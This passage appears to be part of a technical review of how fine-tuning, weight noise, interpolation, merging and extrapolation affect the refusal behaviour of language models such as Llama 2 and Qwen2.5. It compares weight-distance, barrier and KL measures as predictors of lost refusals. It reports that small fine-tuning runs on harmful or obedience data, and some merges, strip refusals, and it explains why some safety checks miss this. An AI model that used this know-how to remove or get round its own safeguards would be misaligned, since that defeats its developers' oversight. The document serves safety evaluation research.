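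The lower figures seem more plausible. If a typical weight is about 0.02, noise of 0.01 is a relative change of about 50%, and Peng and colleagues' models broke completely at that level. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), which tested code generation in other models, also found that performance suffered at noise levels of about 0.003 to 0.005. Qwen's coding score fell at a similar level in Chen and colleagues' scan. The table therefore starts with the most cautious width, 0.001. It combines distances from both versions of Chen and colleagues' paper, and its percentages assume a typical weight of 0.02.

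| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | L2 distance | Approximate relative weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.001 per weight | 84 | 5% |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 | 15% |
| From the chat model back to the base model | 26 | 1.5% |
| To Alibaba's further-trained version | 152 | 9% |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00005 | 101 | 6% |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00002 | 38 | 2% |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.2% |
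| Harmful examples, learning rate 0.00005 | 27 | 1.6% |
| Harmful examples, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.07 | 0.004% |

The base model is Qwen2.5-7B before Alibaba trained it to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. That training moved the weights a distance of only 26, less than a third of how far random noise can move them without changing the safety score. A model could therefore lose everything it learned in that training while staying well inside the basin measured by random noise.

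The run on harmful examples at the higher learning rate moved the weights about the same distance, 27. Chen and colleagues describe severe damage along its direction, though they give no safety score at exactly that distance. Their smoothing guarantee covers distances of only about 0.01, so it doesn't apply even to the shortest run in the table.

Peng and colleagues report safety scores for their fine-tuning runs but not how far the weights moved, which we can estimate roughly. Five passes over ten harmful examples take at most 50 training steps. AdamW, the optimizer they used, typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a common learning rate of 0.00002, no weight would move by more than about 0.001, or roughly 5% of a typical weight. That is the spacing between points on their scanning grid, and a flat region visible on the grid must be at least that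 wide. Yet this training raised Llama 2's attack success rate to 85.2%.

Direction explains the difference much better than distance, because random noise barely moves the model in any particular direction. The chat model is a distance of 26 from the base model, and noise of 0.001 per weight typically moves the model only about 0.0008 along the line between them, or 0.003% of that distance.

"Basin" can mean two things here. Bach and colleagues define it as the connected set of all weight settings with an acceptable attack success rate. A model that stays in this set is safe by definition, but nobody knows the set's full shape. The second meaning is what a random scan measures, the distance at which typical noise starts to do harm. Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as it stays within the basin, which is true only under the first meaning.

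### Noise as an upper limit on damage

Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, so it should do less harm than random noise, which would make noise an upper limit on the damage. Their measurements on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights contradict this for weight changes of equal size. They measured the model's loss on its original training text (lower is better) after adding noise, and again after fine-tuning on other data. In each row below, the fine-tuned models' weights had moved only a hundredth as far as the noisy model's.

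| Noise per weight | Loss with noise | Loss after web text | Loss after mathematics | Loss after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 3.39 | 3.59 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 4.90 | 4.27 | 5.04 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 7.13 | 5.99 | 7.00 |

To raise the loss to 3.51, noise had to move the weights about 350 times as far as fine-tuning on web text did. The model is tiny, and the test measures forgetting instead of refusals. However, none of the data was harmful, and the comparison uses the same model and score throughout.

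Noise tolerance could still help rank models by how much they will forget, even if it doesn't bound the damage, but the evidence is mixed. The version trained with weight noise tolerated noise best and forgot least at the longest fine-tuning distances. But a version trained with light dropout, which randomly disturbs a network's internal signals during training, tolerated noise better than the standard model and still forgot more during fine-tuning. At the longest distance measured, its loss after fine-tuning on web text was 10.42, compared with 8.53 for the standard model.

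Guo and colleagues found that choosing training examples to control the direction of the weight change helps only partly. When they chose the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the success rate of attacks on one model still rose to 54.2%, compared with 83% for 100 random ones.

Random scans are more informative about rounding, since rounding errors have no particular direction. *Smaller = Weaker?* reports similar patterns for uniform noise, which resembles rounding error, and for the bell-shaped noise used in most scans. Compressed models generally tolerated further noise better than the originals.

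Chen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to become safer as models grow, because larger models have wider basins and because, in theory, a very wide network can learn a new task while its weights barely move. The theory assumes unlimited width, and they acknowledge that current models don't fully behave this way. Both arguments also concern the distance the weights move, while the comparisons above suggest that direction matters far more. A better test would be to fine-tune models of several sizes on the same data, then measure how far the weights moved and how many requests each model stopped refusing.

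## Interpolating between two models

A random scan reveals little about the direction of a particular update. Once the updated model exists, a developer can follow that direction by mixing the old and new weights in different proportions and testing each mixture. Even if all the mixtures work well, the two models may still behave differently.

### The error barrier

Each mixture has the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ is the old model, θ₁ is the new one, and α runs from 0 to 1. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low at every point on this straight line. The usual measure is the height of the error barrier, which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, take from earlier work by Entezari and colleagues:

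B = max over α of L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) − [(1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁)]

L is the loss on a chosen dataset. The expression in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed linearly from the old model to the new one. Suppose the old model has a loss of 1.0, the new one has 1.4, and the model halfway between them has 1.6. A linear change would give 1.2 at the halfway point, so the actual loss is 0.4 higher. If the gap is smaller everywhere else, B is 0.4.

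Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced this kind of test to see whether random differences between training runs affect where training ends up. They copied an image classifier, trained both copies with the data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points between the two trained models. They counted the models as having no barrier between them if the error stayed less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two models' errors.

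For every network except the smallest, copies made before any training had a barrier between them, and their mixtures did no better than random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies were made later, 3% of the way through training for one small network and 20% of the way through for a larger one.

### Models fine-tuned from the same starting point

Fine-tuning starts long after that early period, so we would expect few barriers between fine-tuned versions of one model. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) confirmed this for image models. They fine-tuned a network on chest X-rays, photographs or drawings, and generally found no barrier between two runs on the same data. Networks trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights.

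Distance alone doesn't explain why some pairs of networks have a clear barrier between them and others don't. On chest X-rays, the two fine-tuned networks were 200 apart and the two trained from scratch were 255 apart, yet only the pair trained from scratch had a clear barrier.

Language models fine-tuned with LoRA seem to behave similarly. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that barriers between such models grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference training length. An increase of 0.35 isn't negligible, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30% if the loss is the usual average negative log-probability.

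A barrier can also separate two models that behave identically. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged with weights (2, 0.5) or the rescaled weights (0.5, 2), but the halfway weights (1.25, 1.25) multiply the input by about 1.56. With an input of 1 and squared error as the loss, B is about 0.32.

Researchers try to remove such barriers by rearranging one model's weights without changing what it computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes the rearrangements that transformers allow, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to published models trained independently. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), two models are typically linearly connected only if their weights have been aligned in this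 way or they shared the early part of their training. An updated model already shares that training with the original, so a difference in how their weights are arranged is a less likely cause of any barrier between them.

### A smooth path between different behaviors

The barrier formula subtracts a steady change from one model to the other, so it doesn't measure how much the two models differ. For example, Peng and colleagues measured attack success rates along lines between models.

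Peng and colleagues first interpolated between Llama 2's base model and its chat model. They tested each point with two prompt formats, because the two models use different ones. In both formats, the chat model had a much lower attack success rate than the base model. The rate stayed flat near the chat model, so a small step back toward the base model didn't weaken refusals. This surprised them, because fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily that they thought even small weight changes around the chat model might sharply raise the rate.

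They then plotted the plane through three models: the chat model, a version fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and a version fine-tuned on those examples plus 100 safe ones. Checkpoints from the harmful run moved farther from the chat model after each pass over the data and eventually left the safe region, ending with an attack success rate of 95.4%. The version trained on the mix stayed inside the region, and its rate was 0.2%, the same as the chat model's. It stayed there even though it processed four times as many examples, with ten passes over 200 examples compared with the harmful run's five passes over 100.

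The barrier formula can also be applied to the attack success rate on the line from the chat model to the harmful version. If the rate rose steadily from 0.2% to 95.4%, B would be zero. If it stayed at 0.2% until the halfway point and then jumped to 95.4%, B would be about 48 percentage points, even though the final model is equally unsafe in both cases.

Researchers usually compute the barrier from the loss on ordinary text or a task, which can completely hide a change in behavior. Suppose one filter refuses harmful requests and another refuses requests containing the word "bomb". If every harmful request in the test set contains that word and no harmless one does, both filters score perfectly. If the refusal score is a weighted sum of the two signals, every mixture of the filters does too, so the barrier B is zero. But the second filter lets through every harmful request that avoids the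 word.

Some developers interpolate between two models because the models behave differently. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes an Instruct model with a Thinking model and cites linear mode connectivity as the reason the mixtures work.

### Barriers and how a model solves its task

A barrier can still be informative when it appears. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on several text classification tasks. Models for the same task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often do this by checking for shared words, but then it wrongly concludes that "the nurse thanked the pilot" implies "the pilot thanked the nurse".

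The models did similarly well on ordinary examples but very differently on sentences designed to expose this shortcut. Juneja and colleagues found no large barriers between models that relied on shared words, or between models that handled the difficult sentences well. But they did find barriers between the two groups, even in the loss on ordinary examples. They found similar groups when the task was to recognize paraphrases. A model's group predicted its performance on the difficult sentences much better than the sharpness of its loss did.

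This result is an exception to the rule that fine-tuned versions of one model share a low-loss region. It also shows that a barrier measured on familiar data can reveal a difference on unfamiliar data, which would be useful to a developer worried about refusals. However, the two groups also differed somewhat on ordinary examples, so the barrier wasn't the only sign of the difference.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in image classifiers. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to an input leave both models' performance intact. To create a shortcut, they added to training images a small box whose position indicated the correct label. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on images without boxes.

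Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate usually produced no barrier between the original and fine-tuned models, and both relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned model ignored the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no rearrangement of the weights can remove the barrier between two models, the models use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer.

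Ordinary tests could easily have missed that the classifier still relied on the shortcut after fine-tuning. In one experiment, 60% of the original training images had boxes that indicated the label, and the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 2,500 images without boxes. It then classified 75.7% of clean images correctly, but only 23.6% of images with a randomly placed box. When they replaced the picture and kept the box, it gave the label that matched the box 83.4% of the time.

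The researchers then added one training objective to create a barrier and another to make the model's internal activity similar for images with and without boxes. The resulting classifier got 74.1% of clean images and 73.4% of images with random boxes right.

Lubana and colleagues explicitly don't claim the converse, that models without a barrier between them must share mechanisms. They point out that any weighted average of two solutions to a set of linear equations is also a solution, however different the two are, as with the two filters above.

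Nobody appears to have repeated either study on large chat models to measure refusals. The billion-parameter work measures loss along the path, plus accuracy for image models and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) for language models. None of these would reliably detect lost refusals. Indirect evidence also suggests that connected models may not keep their refusals. LoRA-tuned models seem to stay fairly well connected, yet Springer and colleagues' LoRA runs on harmful requests made both of their models highly harmful. Settling this would require measuring barriers and refusals in the same runs.

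### Merging safe and less safe models

Developers use interpolation to merge models. A simple merge of two fine-tuned models uses the weights at one point on the line between them, often the midpoint. The lack of a barrier helps explain why the merged model works at all, but not which model's behavior it will have.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Their own experiment shows that a merge can be far from an even compromise. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google, to grade medical prompts by how harmful they were, and another to refuse harmful prompts written to get around safeguards. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. The table omits SLERP, which interpolates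 along an arc, because its results were nearly the same as the simple average's.

| Model | Refuses adversarial prompts | Grades harm correctly | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Simple average | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 0.6% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 0.8% | 72.9% |

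The simple average kept most of the refusals but graded medical prompts worse than random guessing among the four levels. If behavior mixed in the same proportions as the weights, it would have refused 44% of adversarial prompts and graded 39% of medical prompts correctly. The grading model had learned to output grades, so its low refusal rate doesn't mean it helped with harmful requests. The experiment therefore didn't quite merge a safe model with a dangerous one.

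Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the updates. The two updates were almost perpendicular, but in each layer the refusal update was four to five times as large. TIES and DARE-TIES favor large changes, which strengthens the effect. When they retrained the refusing model on far fewer examples, the simple average refused only 58.8% of adversarial prompts and DARE-TIES 29.2%. The smaller dataset also weakened the refusing model itself, which refused 77.0%, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the update's size from that of the model's weaker refusals.

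If the size of the updates decides the outcome, a merge could just as easily erase refusals when the safety update is small and the other model's update is large. For example, chat training moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights only about a quarter as far as one of the ordinary Alpaca runs did.

Merging a chat model with its own base model carries a more obvious safety risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with mixing proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share grew, settling near the base model's level of roughly 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. But WMDP measures what a model knows, so its scores could stay flat even if the model stopped refusing harmful requests entirely.

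The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Interpolation doesn't guarantee this, because a merged model can be less safe than both of the models it combines. It might also follow instructions as well as the chat model while refusing as rarely as the base model, which would make it more useful to an attacker than either model. A company that replaces its chat model with a merge needs to know whether the merge is as safe as the chat model, not the base model.

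Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The survey still calls for testing merged models with benchmarks and adversarial prompts, and warns that their safety may vary with the capability involved.

### Extrapolating past the aligned model

If moving from the base model to the aligned model adds refusals, continuing in the same direction might make them harder to remove. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested this without any further training. They took the weight difference between the aligned and base models, which other methods use to constrain fine-tuning, and amplified its strongest directions:

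new weights = base weights + ΔW + α × (the part of ΔW in its k strongest directions)

ΔW is the change that alignment made to a weight matrix. In the main experiment, k was 6 and α was 1.25, which made this part of the change 2.25 times as large as before. The researchers used Llama-2-7B, which they had aligned with 65,600 examples of human preferences. After fine-tuning, they measured the attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4o mini gave the answer the worst of five harmfulness scores.

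| Later fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the aligned model had an attack success rate of 0% and the extrapolated model's was similarly low, so a test of refusals would hardly have distinguished them. Yet fine-tuning on the same harmful data made the aligned model far more vulnerable than the extrapolated one. Perin and colleagues explain this with a plot of attack success rates, in which the aligned model lies in a narrow valley and the extrapolated model lies in a wider flat area. The explanation is plausible, but the plot covers only two directions, and the fine-tuned models don't necessarily lie in that plane, so it shows only their projections.

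The benefit of LoX varied with the model and the size of the step. In a Llama model aligned on only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the attack success rate after obedience training from 69.3% to 81.3%. In a version of Mistral aligned on the larger dataset, it lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca only from 69% to 66%. On the main Llama model, the rate after obedience training rose to 97.6% with an α of 0.5 and six directions, but fell to 7.3% with an α of 1 and 100 directions.

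Some of these differences may be noise. The 42.3% in the table is an average of three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%. In different places, the paper gives attack success rates of 33%, 47% and 53% for the Llama model with less alignment data after mathematics training.

Extrapolation also made the model less useful before any fine-tuning. Its helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, and some of its refusals became just "No". At an α of 1.5 it began to produce nonsense. Anyone who measures only attack success could mistake this for improved safety, because a model that produces nonsense can't give harmful instructions.

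### What a barrier test is good for

A barrier test takes little compute. With 11 mixtures and 200 texts, a developer needs 2,200 loss measurements and no generated answers. A large barrier after a supposedly minor update is a good reason to investigate, because the model may now solve its tasks differently.

Finding no barrier is much weaker evidence, because fine-tuned models usually have none. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 updates damage refusals, and that barriers appear in three of those 30 and in one of the other 70. Finding a barrier would raise the estimated chance of damage from 30% to 75%, while finding none would lower it only to 28%. A developer can therefore treat a barrier as a warning, but can't clear an update for release just because it has no barrier.

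Like Springer and colleagues' overlap score, the test requires the finished update, so the developer could run safety prompts instead. If the new model has lost refusals, testing refusals along the line between the two models is more useful than measuring loss. A mixture closer to the old model might keep both the refusals and most of the new skill, but it would need its own safety tests.

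## Which measures of distance predict behavioral change

Barrier tests and random scans examine one model or one update at a time. Researchers can compare distance measures by training many models, recording how far each model's weights moved by each measure and how much of its earlier behavior it lost, and checking which measure best tracks the amount of behavior lost.

In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B using LoRA with six ranks, from 8 to 256, on either OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions with answers, or a set of recent news articles. The study measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. As the loss on the new data fell, forgetting rose in nearly a straight line, largely regardless of rank.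 Fitted curves accounted for 95% of the variation (R²) for OpenOrca and 97% for the news articles. Using a lower rank, which trains fewer weights, therefore reduced forgetting mainly by making the model learn less.

A single measure of forgetting can't predict changes in every behavior. At rank 8, training on news damaged reasoning more than training on OpenOrca did, but it damaged refusals less. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. It refused 24 after training on news articles and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

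### Hundreds of runs on a toy task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared a much wider range of measures to find out why models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

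The experiments used a three-layer network and a task called ParityMNIST because reinforcement learning on language models takes too much computing power to repeat hundreds of times. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, even or odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, as is often true of language tasks.

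The network first learned from 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy on clothing it lost. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. One supervised version always labeled even digits 0 and odd digits 1, while another labeled even digits either 0 or 4 and odd digits either 1 or 5. With 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two passes over the data, each method had 60 combinations of settings, or about 500 models counting checkpoints saved during training.

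For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict the amount of forgetting from it. The last column, calculated from R², gives the curve's typical error as a percentage of the standard deviation of forgetting across models.

| Measure of change | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: forward KL | 0.96 | 20% |
| Outputs: reverse KL | 0.93 | 26% |
| Outputs: total variation | 0.80 | 45% |
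| Outputs: L2 distance | 0.56 | 66% |
| Weights: Fisher-weighted L2 norm | 0.58 | 65% |
| Weights: spectral norm | 0.58 | 65% |
| Weights: L1 norm | 0.34 | 81% |
| Internal activity: L1 distance | 0.52 | 69% |
| Internal activity: L2 distance | 0.55 | 67% |

Forward KL, the KL divergence used in earlier sections, averages over the old model's outputs, while reverse KL averages over the new model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues measured both using only pictures of digits, and these measures predicted the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing.

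The weight measures predicted forgetting to some extent, but much less reliably than the KL measures. Some small weight changes caused forgetting, and some large ones did not. The Fisher-weighted norm performed badly, which is surprising because its Fisher matrix came from the clothing pictures and so used information about the old task that the KL measures lacked. It may have performed badly because a Fisher matrix describes sensitivity only near the weights where it was calculated.

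The fit alone doesn't show that KL causes forgetting, since both could increase with longer or more aggressive training. The checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so 500 models provide less evidence than 500 independent runs. To test the idea directly, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network's outputs closest to the original in KL, then did supervised fine-tuning on those labels. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, on this task, the choice of target outputs matters more than the training method.

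### Why reinforcement learning changes the outputs less

Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. Any even label counts as correct, so the network is right 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples labels from the network and strengthens the even ones, so in the ideal case each even label rises to 0.2. Supervised training on the label 0 instead pushes that label's probability to 1 and the others to 0. Both networks then always answer correctly, but the reverse KL from the original is 0.22 after reinforcement learning and 1.83 after supervised training.

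The difference comes from on-policy training, which is learning from answers the current model generates. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for certain families of distributions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to whichever perfect solution has the lowest reverse KL from the starting point. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the best predictor in the table was forward rather than reverse KL. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model than for predicting how much behavior will change.

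Their experiment on chemistry questions supports the explanation. They compared four training objectives. Two were on-policy and two used fixed answers, and one of each pair also penalized wrong answers. Models trained on-policy forgot less than those trained on fixed answers, with or without the penalty.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on other tasks by an average of 27.8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.4. Supervised fine-tuning also caused far less forgetting when the model generated a new set of answers before each pass over the data. The other tasks included two safety datasets, which is unusual in this literature, but the average also includes mathematics and general knowledge, so it doesn't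 show how often the model still refused.

### Sparse updates and 16-bit rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. If so, the number of changed weights might explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the weight updates in their runs were sparse because of the number format. They trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the representable numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step changes a weight of 0.02 by less than about 0.00006, the result rounds back to the old value. The learning rate roughly caps the size of an Adam step. They used learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning on language models, so many steps would have left such a weight unchanged. When they repeated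 the training in 32 bits, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

Rank did not help predict behavioral change either, because every training method produced full-rank updates. A developer who counts changed weights should check the number format before interpreting the count.

### A weaker fit in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these scores as the models got better at their new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the task was mathematics.

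KL on the new task still tracked forgetting, but R² was 0.71, down from 0.96. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. At this R², the curve's typical error is about 54% of the standard deviation of forgetting. If that standard deviation were 10 points, the prediction would typically be off by more than 5 points. An average fit like this sets no upper limit on the damage from a single update. Shenfeld and colleagues ranked all the measures only on the toy task, so we don't know how the weight norms would have compared in language models.

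Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found a less consistent relationship between KL and forgetting. They taught models new facts from two document collections, using several training methods. For each model and collection, they calculated the correlation between KL on the new documents and forgetting of two older skills.

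| Model | New documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical texts | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical texts | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models with a larger KL tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, and none reaches the roughly ±0.81 needed for significance at the 5% level. Training on the biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, which left less for any measure to predict. These results don't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, but KL wouldn't have helped Padmanabhan and colleagues choose among their runs, and a developer with half a dozen candidate updates would be in much the same position.

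Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested only one model, Qwen2.5-3B. It kept more of its earlier skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone, even though its KL from the original was larger. After reinforcement learning, it also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original had relied on for chemistry questions, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

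Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to skills that had improved most during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. For example, post-training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 57 to 81, and fine-tuning on news documents lowered it to 66. Models also learn much of their refusal behavior in post-training, so refusals may be similarly fragile, but none of the seven benchmarks tested them.

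### KL on the right prompts

Most of these studies measure lost capabilities, and KL on the new task is weak evidence about refusals. A model can have a KL of zero on mathematics problems and still have lost its refusals. Barriers measured on ordinary text have the same limitation.

KL measured on the old task, on the other hand, gives an actual bound. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

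change in average score on the old task ≤ B × √(H × K / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and K is the average KL per token over old-task prompts and answers written by the old model. If we score a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0, B is 1.

This bound can be tight. In the earlier example of a refusal whose probability fell from 0.55 to 0.475, the KL was 0.0112 at one token and zero at the other 99. The bound allows a change of 7.5 percentage points, which is almost exactly what happened. Longer answers need a smaller KL per token. To guarantee that the refusal rate stays within 5 points over 500 tokens, the average KL must be at most 0.00001 per token. The bound applies only to sampled answers, not to greedy decoding, under which the same small update flipped the refusal completely.

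Luo, Wang and colleagues say that KL on the new task can replace KL on the old one only when the two tasks are sufficiently similar. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, and the standard KL penalty, calculated on the current task, didn't prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports much less forgetting when the penalty is calculated on old data or on substitute text generated by the original model. Developers who want to use KL as a safety check should therefore measure it on harmful requests. Like a refusal test, this requires the finished model, but it doesn't require a judge to decide which answers count as refusals.

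### Distance toward a dangerous model

A weight norm treats all directions alike, so a natural improvement is to measure only movement toward a model known to be unsafe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with LoRA. It defines a danger direction as the weight change from fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe examples, and derives two of them, one from the Aegis dataset and one from BeaverTails. It defines a safety direction as the weight change from training the model to prefer safe answers.

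They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved along each direction. The weights moved steadily along both danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. After about 6 units of movement toward danger, the model's safety score had fallen only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Damage was therefore far from proportional to distance, even along a relevant direction. The weights moved toward danger in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, although the late drop in score was less pronounced in one of them.

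The danger directions and the ordinary updates both came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from a different training method. Some of the apparent movement toward danger might therefore be movement that any supervised fine-tuning causes. A direction from another harmless dataset would be a useful control.

Wang and colleagues used the same directions to score individual training examples before fine-tuning. Their method, SQSD, calculates the small update that one example would cause and scales it to length 1 in each weight matrix. It then subtracts the update's projection on the safety direction from its projection on the danger direction and adds up the results. To test the scores, they fine-tuned separate models on five sets of 1,000 examples, ordered from highest-scoring to lowest-scoring. The table gives the attack success rates for the BeaverTails direction.

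| Model and data | Highest scores | Second set | Third set | Fourth set | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
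| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The attack success rate fell at every step from the highest-scoring of the five sets to the lowest in 10 of 12 settings, counting both danger directions. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing this in any one setting. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the five sets correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

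This is the strongest evidence so far that a measurement on the weights can predict lost refusals before an update. Unlike the overlap score that Springer and colleagues tested, this measurement doesn't require the finished update, and Wang and colleagues tested it on refusals instead of general capabilities. But the scores rank datasets and don't predict how much damage each will do. The third set from Dolly gave an attack success rate of 10% on Qwen3-8B and 37% on Llama-3.1-8B.

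Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which used a reward model to score the safety of each example's text without using the weights of the model being fine-tuned. The average gap between the riskiest and safest sets was 44 points, which matched SQSD with the Aegis direction but was smaller than the 55 points with the BeaverTails direction. The reward model was much worse at ordering the sets in between, and got all five in the right order in only one of six settings.

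SQSD also depends on the starting weights at which the developer calculates the gradients. Wang and colleagues chose weights where small changes strongly affected safety, including checkpoints from earlier fine-tuning runs. With less sensitive starting weights, the gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly fell from 69 points to 37. A developer would therefore have to do some fine-tuning and safety testing first to get reliable scores.

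### Fast changes in behavior and slow changes inside

The same distance moved in the weights can also correspond to different behavioral changes at different stages of training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with a known grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six rules for expanding each symbol. During fine-tuning, they tested whether the models still used the missing rules when writing and still understood them in a prompt.

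The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their writing, but they continued to understand them for orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo, Lee and colleagues explain this with two kinds of movement in the weights. If every Adam step pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. If the direction of each step is random, it moves only about η√t, so 10,000 random steps take it about as far as 100 steps in the same direction.

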